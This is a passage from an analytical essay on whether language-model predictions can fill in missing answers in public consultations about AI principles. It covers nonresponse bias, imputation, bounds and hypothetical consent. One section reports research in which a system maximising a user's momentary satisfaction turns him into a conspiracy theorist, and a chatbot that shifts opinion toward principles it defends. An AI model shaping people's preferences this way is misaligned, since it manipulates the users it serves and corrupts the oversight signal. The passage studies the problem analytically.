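A language model can draw on what people have written about similar subjects, so few questions will be entirely new to it. Its estimates can still be far off, as they were for some of the new questions in the Baltimore survey. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) also cites earlier research in which changes in wording affected language models' answers but not people's. A developer might therefore get different predictions from two phrasings of a new principle and have no human answers to show which is more accurate.

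A recent survey doesn't necessarily test a model on new questions. Holtdirk and colleagues repeated their imputation experiment on a German election survey from 2025. The OpenAI model they used could not have memorised the answers, because its training cut-off was before the survey, but the ten questions were the same ones they had used from the 2021 survey.

Surveying people is usually a cheap way to fill this kind of gap in knowledge. If 600 randomly chosen people answer the new question, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

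### No opinion exists yet

Imputing a value for an empty cell assumes that the value exists. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from the international council that harmonises rules for drug trials, defines missing data as data that would be meaningful but that nobody collected, and distinguishes them from data that do not exist. For example, a patient's blood pressure reading is missing if a nurse forgot to take it, but does not exist if the patient had already died.

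People may also have no opinion on a rule they have never thought about. In the 1950s, researchers asked the same Americans the same political questions up to three times, about two years apart. The political scientist Philip Converse found that on a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 were on the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered at random. He proposed that some people had fixed opinions and the others answered at random. This explanation fitted one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity, almost perfectly, but fitted the others less well.

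If a share $s$ of people have fixed opinions and the rest flip coins, the share who give the same answer twice is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = 0.65$$

which makes $s$ 30%. Suppose 80% of those people approve of a principle. A survey would find that $0.3 \times 80 + 0.7 \times 50 = 59\%$ of the public approves. A model could predict that figure exactly, but most of the approval would come from coin flips.

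*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* examined the same interviews and rejected Converse's conclusion, partly because people's answers can vary even when they have real attitudes. Suppose each person leans one way and gives the answer on that side 77% of the time. The chance that someone gives the same answer twice is $0.77^2 + 0.23^2$, which is also about 65%. If equal numbers lean each way on a yes-or-no question, three interviews can't distinguish this public from Converse's. A fourth could, because 39% of people in Converse's public would give the same answer all four times, compared with 36% in this one. The difference matters to a developer because 70% of people in Converse's public have no opinion to infer, while everyone in this one has a leaning that a model could estimate.

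Offering a "no opinion" option doesn't show who lacks an opinion. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of “No Opinion” Response Options on Data Quality*, consider whether it gives people an easy way to avoid thinking about the question. Other people answer questions on topics they don't know. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, describe two explanations. People may choose at random, or they may guess what the question means and answer on that basis. Such a guess may show something about a person's general outlook, but little about their view of the principle itself.

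Psychologists such as Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic have argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it. Revel and Pénigaud use this research to argue that the method of asking shapes the answer. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure, while a public vote makes them accountable for their choice. The two methods can produce different results, and neither result is obviously the voters' real preference.

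We can write $Y_i(a)$ for the answer that person $i$ would give under procedure $a$, such as a two-minute survey or a weekend of deliberation. A missing answer is well defined once the developer names the procedure. Survey answers can help predict $Y_i(\text{survey})$, but they are weak evidence about $Y_i(\text{deliberation})$ unless some people deliberate. In the South Korean test, simulations that matched people's opinions did not necessarily match how those opinions changed.

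Even complete opinions don't determine what a group wants. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters and three options:

| Voters | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

A wins if only first choices count. If voters instead give two points to their first choice and one to their second, B wins by 9 points to 8. Neither a perfect model of all seven people nor a vote would settle which rule to use. This is partly why Revel and Pénigaud call the collective will indeterminate.

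A developer can still make a limited claim that others can test. It can openly choose a procedure for consulting people, put a random sample through it, and predict what everyone else would have said under the same procedure. Asking people gives meaning to the missing answers of those who weren't asked, but whoever runs the consultation has to choose how to ask and how to count the answers.

### The silence is itself a position

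Some people have a clear opinion and withhold it on purpose. In December 2021, France held a third referendum on independence in New Caledonia, its territory in the Pacific. According to Reuters' *Final results of New Caledonia referendum shows most voters stayed away* (2021), France had refused to delay the vote for a traditional period of mourning after a surge in Covid infections. The indigenous Kanak population, who mostly favour independence, called for a boycott. The Strategist's *France under Pacific scrutiny after New Caledonia referendum impasse* (2021) gives the results of this vote and the previous one, from which we can work out roughly how each side's share of the whole electorate changed:

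| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 85.7% | 43.9% |
| Share of votes for staying with France | 53.3% | 96.5% |
| Votes for staying, as a share of the electorate | about 46% | about 42% |
| Votes for independence, as a share of the electorate | about 40% | about 2% |

A model trained only on the 2021 ballots would predict that 96.5% of the absent voters wanted to stay with France. A model that also had the 2020 results could estimate overall support for staying at close to 53%, which may be about right. But both models would fill in ballots for people who rejected the vote itself. The boycotters' view on independence was already well known, and predicted yeses and noes can't record their objection to the vote. *A Decolonisation Test for France in the Pacific* (Chappell, 2022) quotes a local historian's warning that without the Kanak the vote would still be legal but no longer legitimate.

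Canada's government met a similar refusal when it consulted the public on AI strategy in October 2025. In an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025), organisations and academics objected to the 30-day timetable, leading questions and a task force without human rights representatives. They wrote that they "jointly refuse to participate in and validate" the process.

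ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the industry department's summary, reports more than 11,300 participants and 64,600 responses to 26 questions. That averages fewer than six responses per participant, so almost four-fifths of the possible responses are missing. The department used four language models to read the submissions and find common themes. If it had also used them to fill in the missing responses, it could not have represented a refusal to accept a question's premise. Suppose a question asked which industries should adopt AI first. Every predicted answer would name an industry, even for people who think the government should address AI's harms before promoting adoption.

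The obvious remedy is to record refusal as an answer, separate from other kinds of non-response. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does something similar in a study of HIV in Malawi. Some test results were missing because staff were careless or people had moved house, which probably had nothing to do with HIV status. The paper treats people whose results were missing for these reasons as a random sample of everyone, which narrows the range of possible estimates.

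In the 1,000-person example, suppose 500 of the 600 silent people never received the invitation because of a random email fault, and the other 100 wrote back to reject the consultation. The developer can set the 500 aside. Of the remaining 500 people, 300 approve, 100 disapprove and 100 refuse. If refusals don't count, approval is 300 out of 400, or 75%, and the principle passes a 70% cut-off. If they do count, approval is 300 out of 500, or 60%, and the principle fails. No prediction can settle which is right, because the disagreement is about whether refusals should count.

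Treating all silence as protest would also be wrong. About 14% of New Caledonia's voters stayed home in 2020, when there was no boycott on this scale. Asking people why they did not take part can separate those who object from those who were busy. But repeating the same question to people who object to it won't help, so refusal is a problem for consultation too. The Canadian groups asked for a later deadline, a more representative task force and a rewritten survey. In January 2026 civil society groups opened their own consultation, which ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026) presents as a response to the government's.

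### Preferences read from behaviour

Developers can also try to infer preferences from what people do, such as which chatbot response they choose or how often they return. People make mistakes, so developers have to estimate both what people want and how their choices go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing behaviour alone is not enough to separate the two.

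They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores each action by how much the person values it, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour. An explanation fits if $p(R)$ equals the observed behaviour $\pi$. Suppose a user always picks a flattering response over a candid one. At least three explanations fit:

| What the user wants | How the user chooses |
|---|---|
| Flattery | Picks what she wants most |
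| Candour | Picks what she wants least |
| Neither in particular | Always picks flattery, whatever she wants |

All three predict the same choice every time, so watching her for longer won't help. The same problem arises with any behaviour $\pi$, because for every reward function there is a planner that produces $\pi$ from it.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the seemingly absurd one that a person always picks what she wants least. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. All three rows in the table are simple by this measure, since each takes little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the wants and the way of choosing adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a preference from its opposite.

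A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The paper offers arguments like this one for its conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, but does not prove it.

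A common approach is to assume that people choose what they want most of the time. If a user values flattery over candour by an amount $d$, the chance that she picks the flattering response is

$$P(\text{flattery}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}$$

where $\beta$ is how reliably she acts on her preferences. If she picks flattery 70% of the time, $\beta d$ is 0.85. She could have $\beta = 0.85$ and $d = 1$, or $\beta = -0.85$ and $d = -1$, in which case she prefers candour. Developers assume that $\beta$ is positive. This is usually reasonable, but it fails where people make the same mistake repeatedly, as with someone who keeps talking to a chatbot late at night and regrets it every morning.

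Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as a mistake and cannot be learned from observation alone. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. A developer could assume, for example, that a limit the user set in advance reflects her wishes better than her decision to ignore it at midnight.

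Asking the user what she wants gives the developer much better evidence. But speaking is also behaviour, so the proof applies to her answer too, and the developer has to assume that people usually mean what they say. Most people would accept that assumption, which makes the problem manageable in practice. Some answers are still unreliable, since even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values.

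### The system changes the opinions it follows

All these problems concern opinions at one moment, but a deployed AI system can also change what people think. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more of them.

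The first such step scores −100 by Bob's original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. If doing nothing scores 0, a system that always shows him conspiracy theories gets a total of

$$-100 + 100(H-1)$$

over $H$ steps. This is positive whenever $H$ is more than 2, so a system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him. Training it on his original preferences prevents this, but has a different drawback. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, the system will keep him that way.

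The same process can hide an error in an alignment target. Suppose 60% of the public supports a principle, but a model estimates 75% and the developer adopts it. The chatbot then defends the principle in conversation, and each year a tenth of the remaining opponents change their minds. Support rises to 64%, then 68%, then 71%. In a random survey in the third year, the principle would pass a 70% cut-off that it would have failed before release.

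A developer could measure how far the system moved opinion by surveying people before release and delaying release in randomly chosen regions. The developer would still have to decide whether to follow the old opinions or the new ones. Some influence is welcome. If Bob were a student who hated mathematics until a patient tutor won him over, the numbers could be the same, and most people would favor his later preferences. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. Each either encouraged influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that in many situations the system could only do nothing.

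Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which preferences count when a person's preferences change. Asking people directly can't avoid the problem, because once most of the public uses chatbots, even a perfect survey will record opinions that earlier alignment targets helped to form.

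## How to report the uncertainty

A developer who publishes "75% of the public approves of this principle" would normally add a margin of error. In the 1,000-person example, the usual formula gives 4.2 points for 400 answers, although the true figure was 25 points away. The formula covers only *sampling uncertainty*, which arises because a different random group of people would have given slightly different answers. Filling in missing answers adds *model uncertainty*, because the predictions are based on limited data and would have differed with other data. The developer also doesn't know why people stayed silent. If they did so because they disapproved, a model trained on everyone else's answers will be wrong about them.

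More answers reduce sampling uncertainty and model uncertainty. They reduce uncertainty about the preferences of people who hadn't answered only if they come from those people, so this uncertainty should be reported as a separate number.

### Combining several completed tables

Multiple imputation, which Rubin set out in a 1987 book, accounts for sampling and model uncertainty together. In the 1,000-person example it works like this:

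1. Draw an approval rate for the silent people from the values that the 400 answers make plausible, which lie mostly between 71% and 79%.
2. Draw an answer for each of the 600 silent people, using that rate as the odds.
3. Calculate approval in the completed table, and its variance as if all 1,000 answers were real.
4. Repeat these steps $m$ times and combine the results.

The formulas for combining them are known as Rubin's rules. If table $\ell$ gives an estimate $Q_\ell$ with variance $U_\ell$, the final estimate $\bar{Q}$ is the average of the $Q_\ell$, and its variance is

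$$T = \bar{U} + \left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)B \qquad\text{where}\qquad B = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\left(Q_\ell-\bar{Q}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{U}$, the average of the $U_\ell$, measures uncertainty within each table, and $B$ measures how much the results vary between tables. The extra $1/m$ accounts for having only a few tables.

Suppose five completed tables show approval of 73%, 74%, 75%, 76% and 77%. The average is 75%. In squared percentage points, $\bar{U}$ is about 1.9 and $B$ is $(4+1+0+1+4)/4 = 2.5$, so

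$$T = 1.9 + 1.2 \times 2.5 = 4.9$$

The standard error is the square root, 2.2 points. With only five tables, the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to about 2.2, which makes the margin of error 4.9 points. A developer who treated one completed table as 1,000 real answers would report a margin of 2.7 points.

With a very large number of tables, the margin approaches 4.2 points, the same as for the 400 answers alone. Filling in the other 600 added no information, because the predictions came entirely from the 400 answers.

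### What repeated draws leave out

Running a language model five times to get the five tables usually skips step 1. If the model gives every silent person a 75% chance of approving, and the program draws from that same 75% each time, the tables differ only because of randomness in the individual draws. The margin of error then comes out at 3.4 points instead of 4.2. Even if silence is unrelated to opinion, a 95% interval that narrow contains the true value only about 88% of the time.

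Of the methods Holtdirk and colleagues compared, only a standard form of multiple imputation drew new values for the imputation model's parameters in each table. They note that the other methods, including the language models, can therefore understate the variance. This may partly explain why the language models' intervals missed the true value too often.

The margin shrinks further if the model gives the same prediction for a person every time, as Claude did for almost every voter in the election test by Qi and colleagues. $B$ is then almost zero, which amounts to treating the predictions as real answers.

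A developer who puts respondents' answers in the prompt can recover some of the missing uncertainty by using a different random resample of those respondents for each table. This shows how much the predictions depend on who happened to answer, but not how much they depend on the language model's training, which is the same in every run.

*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), advises researchers to check how much their choice of model and prompt changes the results. It also suggests rerunning fixed test prompts during a project, because companies update their models. Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, because models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake.

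None of this touches the reason for silence. All five tables in the example centre on 75%, and five thousand would too. The economist Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, shows that every completed table approaches the same value as the sample grows, so averaging them can't remove a bias they share. That value is correct only if

$$E[\text{filled-in answer} \mid R=0] = E[Y \mid R=0]$$

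which means that the model must be right, on average, about people who gave no answer. Researchers usually justify this by assuming that the answers are missing at random (MAR), which the data can't test.

Rubin knew that the method depends on a correct model and held that whoever prepares the data is responsible for getting the model right. Manski replies that assigning this responsibility is futile if nobody can show that a model is correct. He also points out that imputation isn't needed to estimate an average. A developer willing to assume that 75% of silent people approve can use 75% directly in the calculation, which gives the same answer with less random noise.

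### What the data allow without assumptions

Manski's alternative is to start by reporting every value that the data allow. Let $r$ be the share of people who answered and $\bar{y}$ their approval rate. Approval among the silent people could be anything from 0 to 100%, so overall approval must lie between

$$r\bar{y} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r\bar{y} + (1-r)$$

In the example, these *worst-case bounds* are 30% and 90%. The range is 60 points wide because 60% of people did not respond, and inviting more people would not narrow it if the response rate stayed the same. If the 1,000 people are a random sample of a larger public, sampling error widens the range slightly, to about 27–92%.

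If the developer must give a single number, the midpoint, 60%, is the most cautious choice. It can't be wrong by more than 30 points, whereas the respondents' 75% would be 45 points too high if everyone who didn't respond disapproved.

*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) combines this kind of bias with sampling error. Its *total margin of error* is the square root of the largest possible value of variance plus squared bias. The paper applies this measure to a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, in which callers tried to contact more than 113,000 voters and reached 1,532. Among those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump to Joe Biden.

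| Assumption about voters who did not respond | Estimate for Trump | Total margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| They have the same preferences as respondents | 54.4% | ±1.3 points |
| Their support for Trump is 0 to 10 points lower | 49.5% | ±5.1 points |
| Between 30% and 70% of them support Trump | 50.1% | ±19.7 points |
| None | 50.1% | ±49.3 points |

(Pollsters usually report a 95% margin, about twice the 1.3 in the top row.) We can learn almost nothing about the electorate from the poll alone, because fewer than 2% of the voters pollsters tried to reach took part. Almost all the precision in a published figure comes from the assumption about voters who didn't respond. Knowing respondents' age or race doesn't narrow the range without some assumption linking them to nonrespondents of the same age or race.

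Applying the bounds to every empty cell in a vote matrix would be far too pessimistic, because many cells are empty only because the platform didn't show that person the statement. In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, 1,002 people took part and statements received at most 139 votes each on average, so the average range would be at least 86 points wide. A developer who knows the platform's rule for choosing statements can use weighting to correct for the gaps it created, and keep the bounds for gaps that participants created, such as by not voting on a statement they were shown. If a platform shows a statement to 150 randomly chosen participants and 135 vote, the range for all participants is only 10 points wide, before sampling error. People who never joined need a separate calculation.

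### Finding where the decision flips

A developer rarely needs to know approval exactly. The decision is whether a principle passes, so a more useful calculation is how different the silent people would have to be to change that decision. Let $\delta$ be the number of points by which their approval is below the respondents'. Overall approval is then

$$\bar{y} - (1-r)\,\delta$$

which is $75 - 0.6\,\delta$ in the example. Setting this equal to the threshold $c$ gives the *tipping point*:

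$$\delta^* = \frac{\bar{y}-c}{1-r}$$

For a 60% threshold, the tipping point is $15/0.6 = 25$ points. At that threshold, the principle passes if more than half of the silent people approve and fails if fewer do. For a 70% threshold, the tipping point is 8 points. The real difference was 42 points, so the principle should have failed at both thresholds.

The tipping point can rank principles differently from the approval rate:

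| Principle | Approval among respondents | Share who answered | Range without assumptions | Tipping point for a 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | 30–90% | 25 points |
| B | 68% | 90% | 61–71% | None |
| C | 62% | 40% | 25–85% | 3 points |

Principle B has less support than Principle A among respondents but is much safer to adopt, because it would pass even if everyone who didn't respond rejected it. The case for Principle C depends almost entirely on assuming that people who didn't respond agree with those who did.

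These figures ignore sampling error. If a developer requires the whole 95% interval to be above 60%, principle A fails once the difference reaches about 18 points. Multiple imputation can do the same calculation and also include model uncertainty. The developer draws the silent people's answers from a lower approval rate than the respondents', combines the estimates from the imputed tables with Rubin's rules, and repeats this with lower rates until the bottom of the interval reaches 60%.

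If a model predicts a different approval rate for the silent people, the report should measure the margin from that prediction. Suppose the model predicts that 85% of them approve, which raises the overall estimate to 81%. The principle still fails if fewer than half of them approve, which would mean the model had overstated their approval by more than 35 points. That margin looks safer than 25 points, but the extra 10 points come from the model.

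### Choosing a plausible range

A tipping point of 25 points is reassuring only if a difference that large is unlikely. Earlier surveys with known errors offer one way to judge this. Delphi–Facebook overestimated vaccination by 17 points and Household Pulse by 14. Only a tiny share of people answered either survey, so respondents differed from everyone else by about the same amounts. But errors in vaccination surveys are weak evidence about who avoids an AI company's consultation. In the example, a developer who took 17 points as the worst plausible case would put approval at no less than 65% and wrongly adopt the principle.

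Answers from silent people are better evidence. In the earlier follow-up example, where all 60 people answered and 20 approved, their approval rate differs from the respondents' by 42 points, give or take about 13, which is clearly beyond the tipping point. Where only 30 answered and 14 approved, the difference is 28 points, give or take 18, and the views of the other 30 remain unknown. In that case, the developer has no good basis for saying that the principle passes.

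Sometimes only the direction in which silent people differ from respondents is clear. Dominitz and Manski used a range of 0 to 10 points in one direction because supporters of a trailing candidate may be less willing to answer polls. For a principle that gives AI companies more discretion, a developer could similarly assume that silent people are 0 to 40 points less favourable. For "The AI should cite its sources", a range that extends in both directions makes more sense. Developers should publish these ranges before they see the results, so that they can't choose narrower ranges for the principles they like.

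Critics object that ranges reflecting the full uncertainty are often too wide to be useful. If only 2% of people responded to a consultation, a developer that adopted only principles that pass under every possible assumption about the missing answers could never adopt one that needed majority support. Rubin argued that the alternatives to multiple imputation either require special skills or generally give invalid answers.

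Manski replies that the interval is wide because the data show so little, and that narrowing it requires an assumption. Researchers can make assumptions as long as these are credible and stated openly. He calls the habit of hiding weak assumptions behind precise results "incredible certitude". The bounds on an approval share are also easy to calculate, with one multiplication and one addition.

The critics are right that the extremes can be unrealistic. Election polls with very low response rates usually miss by a few points, not 49. But pollsters can check their methods against each election result and learn roughly how different the voters who don't respond are. A developer consulting people about chatbot rules has no such record, so it has less reason to dismiss a wide range. Reporting the tipping point alongside the bounds avoids much of the problem, because readers who disagree about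 the plausible range can each see what their own view implies.

### A reporting standard for alignment targets

Developers could publish six items for each principle they adopt or reject. The example assumes the follow-up in which 30 of the 60 people answered.

| Item | Entry for the 1,000-person example |
|---|---|
| Share of answers inferred | 60% |
| Approval without and with the inferred answers | 75% and 75% |
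| Prediction errors by group | Unknown, because 30 validation answers are too few to divide |
| Validation sample and its response rate | 60 silent people drawn at random; 30 answered (50%) and 14 of them approved |
| Tipping point for the 60% threshold, with the plausible range | 25 points; plausible range 0 to 40 |
| Label | "300 people approved. A model predicted that 450 others would." |

A reader can see from these entries that the principle's support is in doubt. A bare "75% (±2.7 points)" would hide this.

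Reporting results with and without inferred answers shows when the model has changed the outcome. Lequeu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a small invented table in which a model correctly predicts 75% of the held-out votes, but its predictions lower one proposition's approval from 80% to 40%. Matching results are less informative because the model may have copied the respondents, including their bias, as it did in the example where both figures are 75%.

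Reports should give each group's error with a plus or minus sign, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did in the hurricane survey. Wang and colleagues therefore propose that researchers routinely report bias by subgroup when the results will inform policy. Accuracy scores for each group aren't enough. Lequeu and colleagues describe two groups with opposite views on two propositions. A model that predicts 50% support for both propositions in both groups is equally inaccurate for each, so it shows no disparity on a standard fairness test even though it has erased their disagreement. Publishing each group's actual and predicted approval would reveal this.

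Developers should report the response rate for the validation sample separately, because some people may not respond to it, just as in the original consultation. A developer who reports "30 validation interviews" without mentioning that another 30 people refused makes the check look stronger than it was.

The label should also be part of the data. If every cell in a published vote matrix records whether a person or a model supplied the answer, along with the model's version and the date, later researchers can remove the predictions or replace them with better ones. Without that record, someone who downloads the completed matrix cannot tell stated opinions from inferred ones.

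### What survey bodies currently require

Two professional codes now cover AI-generated answers. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members amended in June, is stricter about language. It excludes AI-generated responses from the terms "participants" and "respondents" and reserves "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people. ICC/Esomar (2025), a joint code of the International Chamber of Commerce and the research association Esomar, has no such rule but has a wider reach. More than 60 associations in over 50 countries recognize it, and it places duties on clients who commission research as well as on researchers.

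| Item in the proposed standard | AAPOR | ICC/Esomar |
|---|---|---|
| Label for inferred opinions | Researchers must identify AI-generated cases | Researchers and clients must disclose AI or synthetic data that played "a significant role" |
| Share of answers inferred | Number of human responses, and a discussion of any imputation | No specific figure |
| Results with and without inferred answers | Not required | Not required |
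| Errors by group | A general statement of limitations | Known, potential or suspected biases |
| Validation | Where and how researchers checked the AI's output | Extent of human oversight |
| Tipping point | Not required | Not required |

The AAPOR code fits entirely synthetic respondents better than predictions that fill in real people's missing votes. Suppose 1,000 people each vote on 20 of 1,000 statements and a model predicts the other 98% of the votes. The organiser could truthfully report 1,000 human participants, describe the model and mention the imputation without stating that 98% of the votes are predictions. Under the ICC/Esomar code, much depends on what counts as a significant role. An organiser might decide that predicted votes don't play one if they are used only to sort people into opinion groups, as on Polis, even though how people are grouped can determine which principles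 pass.

Rothschild and colleagues class synthetic responses as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. They want researchers to report the number of human respondents but not the number of AI instances. They consider the number of instances ambiguous and too dependent on technical details, such as retries, to indicate much about bias or data quality. For studies that others may want to reproduce, they also recommend disclosing more details, including the model version, the prompts and any known biases.

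Their sample disclosure for a fully synthetic study states that "a margin of error cannot be produced from synthetic responses". This is right when no people took part, since 5,000 simulated answers would have the same unknown bias as 500. When a random sample of people also answers, prediction-powered inference can produce a valid margin, and Rothschild and colleagues recommend it for such mixed data.

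Other guidance is narrower. The Insights Association, a trade body for market research, warns in *Code in Action* that participants may not expect researchers to use their answers to build simulated respondents, and advises researchers to explain this when they ask for consent. ISO 20252, the international standard for market, opinion and social research, dates from 2019. According to Research World's *World Standards Day 2025* (2025), a new edition covering AI was due in May 2026.

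Most of these rules bind only members of the organisations that adopt them. An AI company that runs its own consultation may not belong to any of these organisations, in which case it doesn't have to publish even the number of people it asked.

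## Does an accurate prediction make asking unnecessary?

Suppose a developer had solved every statistical problem and had a model that always predicted what each person would say. The case for no longer asking people then has two premises:

1. Consultation matters because it reveals what people want.
2. A model reveals this equally well at a lower cost.

Even if both are true, asking people wastes their time only if consultation matters solely because it reveals what they want. If consultation matters for any other reason, even a perfect model of their preferences can't fully replace it.

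In Isaac Asimov's 1955 short story "Franchise", a computer's prediction replaces a national election. The computer, Multivac, chooses one American as the voter of the year, asks him some questions, and combines his answers with other data to work out how the election would have gone, so nobody else votes. According to Revel and Pénigaud, the story was inspired by George Gallup's prediction of Roosevelt's victory in 1936 and the computer UNIVAC I's prediction of Eisenhower's landslide in 1952.

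Even if Multivac always chooses the president the country would have elected, replacing the election removes the way to check its predictions. Anyone could compare the 1936 and 1952 forecasts with the votes that followed. Without a vote, nobody would know if Multivac became less accurate. A developer who stops asking people has the same problem, because its last validation sample gets older while opinions change. The second premise therefore stays credible only if the developer keeps asking some people, though a random sample would be enough.

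### What else asking does

An election also gives the winner permission to govern. Even a perfectly accurate forecast doesn't entitle anyone to take office. Similarly, a developer can't accurately claim that the public adopted its principles if the public took no action.

People who are consulted directly can also reject or rewrite the question. On Polis, participants write the statements themselves. Predicting answers leaves the question's premise unchallenged, as it would have in Canada's AI consultation. The developer could have a model suggest other questions, but would still decide whether to request suggestions and how to use them. Direct consultation doesn't guarantee that people can change the question either. Revel and Pénigaud point out that citizens' assemblies, which can meet over many months, have struggled to redefine the issues their organisers gave them.

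Some consultations help people form opinions by exchanging reasons. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a representative sample answers questions, learns about and discusses the issue, then answers again. The second answers estimate what the public would think if it had considered the issue properly. Most of the public hasn't, and a perfect simulation of the discussion wouldn't change that. Suppose 40% of people support a principle today and a model correctly predicts that 60% would after a weekend of discussion. If the developer adopts the principle, most people will live under a rule they don't support, without having heard the arguments that would have persuaded some of them.

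Elections also give people someone to hold to account. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a language model can't fill this role, because it can plausibly justify almost any result but bears no responsibility for it. The developer is still responsible for using the model but can deflect complaints by saying it only did what the public wanted. After a real vote, critics can at least ask the voters whether the result is what they wanted.

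In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that, of the approaches that base a state's legitimacy on the will of its people, only one that gives them control ensures that the state does not dominate them. Control requires more than a match between what people want and what they get. Suppose a model predicts opinions from age, region and party, and 100 out of 1,000 people turn against a principle after a public debate. A vote the next day would show support falling by 10 points, but the model's estimate would stay the same until someone retrained it, because nobody's age, region or party had changed. Even if a perfect model detected the change, people would still depend on the developer to keep running it and to act on the result.

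### Saying that people would have agreed

A defender of substitution might reply that a model can also establish permission, by showing that people would have agreed if asked. Philosophers call such agreement *hypothetical consent*.

The best-known objection comes from Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973). John Rawls had defended two principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they didn't know their own talents, tastes or convictions. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". In his example, two poker players discover during a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other is about to win and refuses. The second player would probably have agreed before the game to abandon such hands. But that only suggests that abandoning the hand is fair, which the first player could argue directly, so the imagined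 agreement adds nothing to the argument.

The same applies when a developer tells an unhappy user that, according to a model, she would have agreed to a rule. If the rule prevents poisonings, that is the reason to have it, and the prediction doesn't supply a good reason where there is none. Predictions matter more for rules that are largely a matter of taste, such as whether a chatbot addresses people by their first names. What people want is most of the reason for such a rule, so an accurate prediction is valuable evidence, though it doesn't give the developer permission.

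In another of Dworkin's examples, a man doesn't know on Monday what his painting is worth and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to force him to sell at that price on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. A developer would make the same mistake if it held people to what they would have said about a rule before they had any experience of the system.

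Dworkin conceded that when a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, having every reason to think he would agree to a transfusion helps to justify giving him one, even if he later objects. The man was already inclined to agree, so he lost nothing by not being consulted. This supports substitution, because an accurate prediction of what people want today is closer to this case than to the painting. But the doctor had no way to ask. If the man were conscious, few people would accept the doctor relying on a model's prediction that he would agree instead of asking him.

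*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) defends a larger role for hypothetical consent. Enoch considers an objection like the one in the poker example: if a patient would agree to a transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live justifies it and the imagined agreement is irrelevant. He answers with the case of an unconscious Christian Scientist who would refuse treatment on religious grounds. The doctor doesn't share her religion, so its doctrines give him no reason to withhold treatment. He has a reason only because she would refuse, and her refusal would come from a commitment central to who she is.

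Enoch then distinguishes two reasons why actual consent matters. One is *non-alienation*, not treating people in ways that conflict with their deep commitments. The other is *sovereignty*, people having the last word on matters that are theirs to decide. To illustrate sovereignty, he imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. Salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments, but if he insists, the decision is his. He concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy non-alienation but never sovereignty.

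This supports some uses of prediction. If a model shows that a small religious group would be deeply offended by a chatbot imitating their dead relatives, the developer has a good reason to prevent this, even without asking them. But most models that infer votes predict quick yes-or-no answers, which may have little to do with people's deep commitments. Enoch also says that his argument is not yet a political one, and that we may not want the state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments. People may be even less willing to let an AI company do so.

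Hypothetical consent also can't cover everyone when a single rule applies to all. If a model correctly predicts that 75% of people would accept a rule, the other 25% would not, and the developer can't tell them they would have agreed. People who lose a vote at least had the same say as everyone else, which gives them some reason to accept the result.

A perfect model might predict that people want to be asked. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book but would resent it if you took it without asking. Similarly, people might approve of a rule but object to a company imposing it without consulting them. In its first Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This was the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared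 with 43% for independent experts. Distrusting companies is different from wanting a vote, but a developer who claims to follow public opinion should also follow it on who makes these decisions.

### Guiding a decision or making it

Revel and Pénigaud compare AI-generated pictures of public opinion to a compass, which helps people find their way but doesn't prescribe a route. One of their arguments against making such results binding is that people can't give informed consent to a process they don't understand. When officials count votes, by contrast, everyone can see that each person counts once, and everyone knows that others can see it too. This objection applies more to some methods than to others. Revel and Pénigaud class Polis and Remesh as interpretable, and two newer systems that rely more on language models as only somewhat interpretable. A developer could answer much of the objection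 by using a simple model and publishing it.

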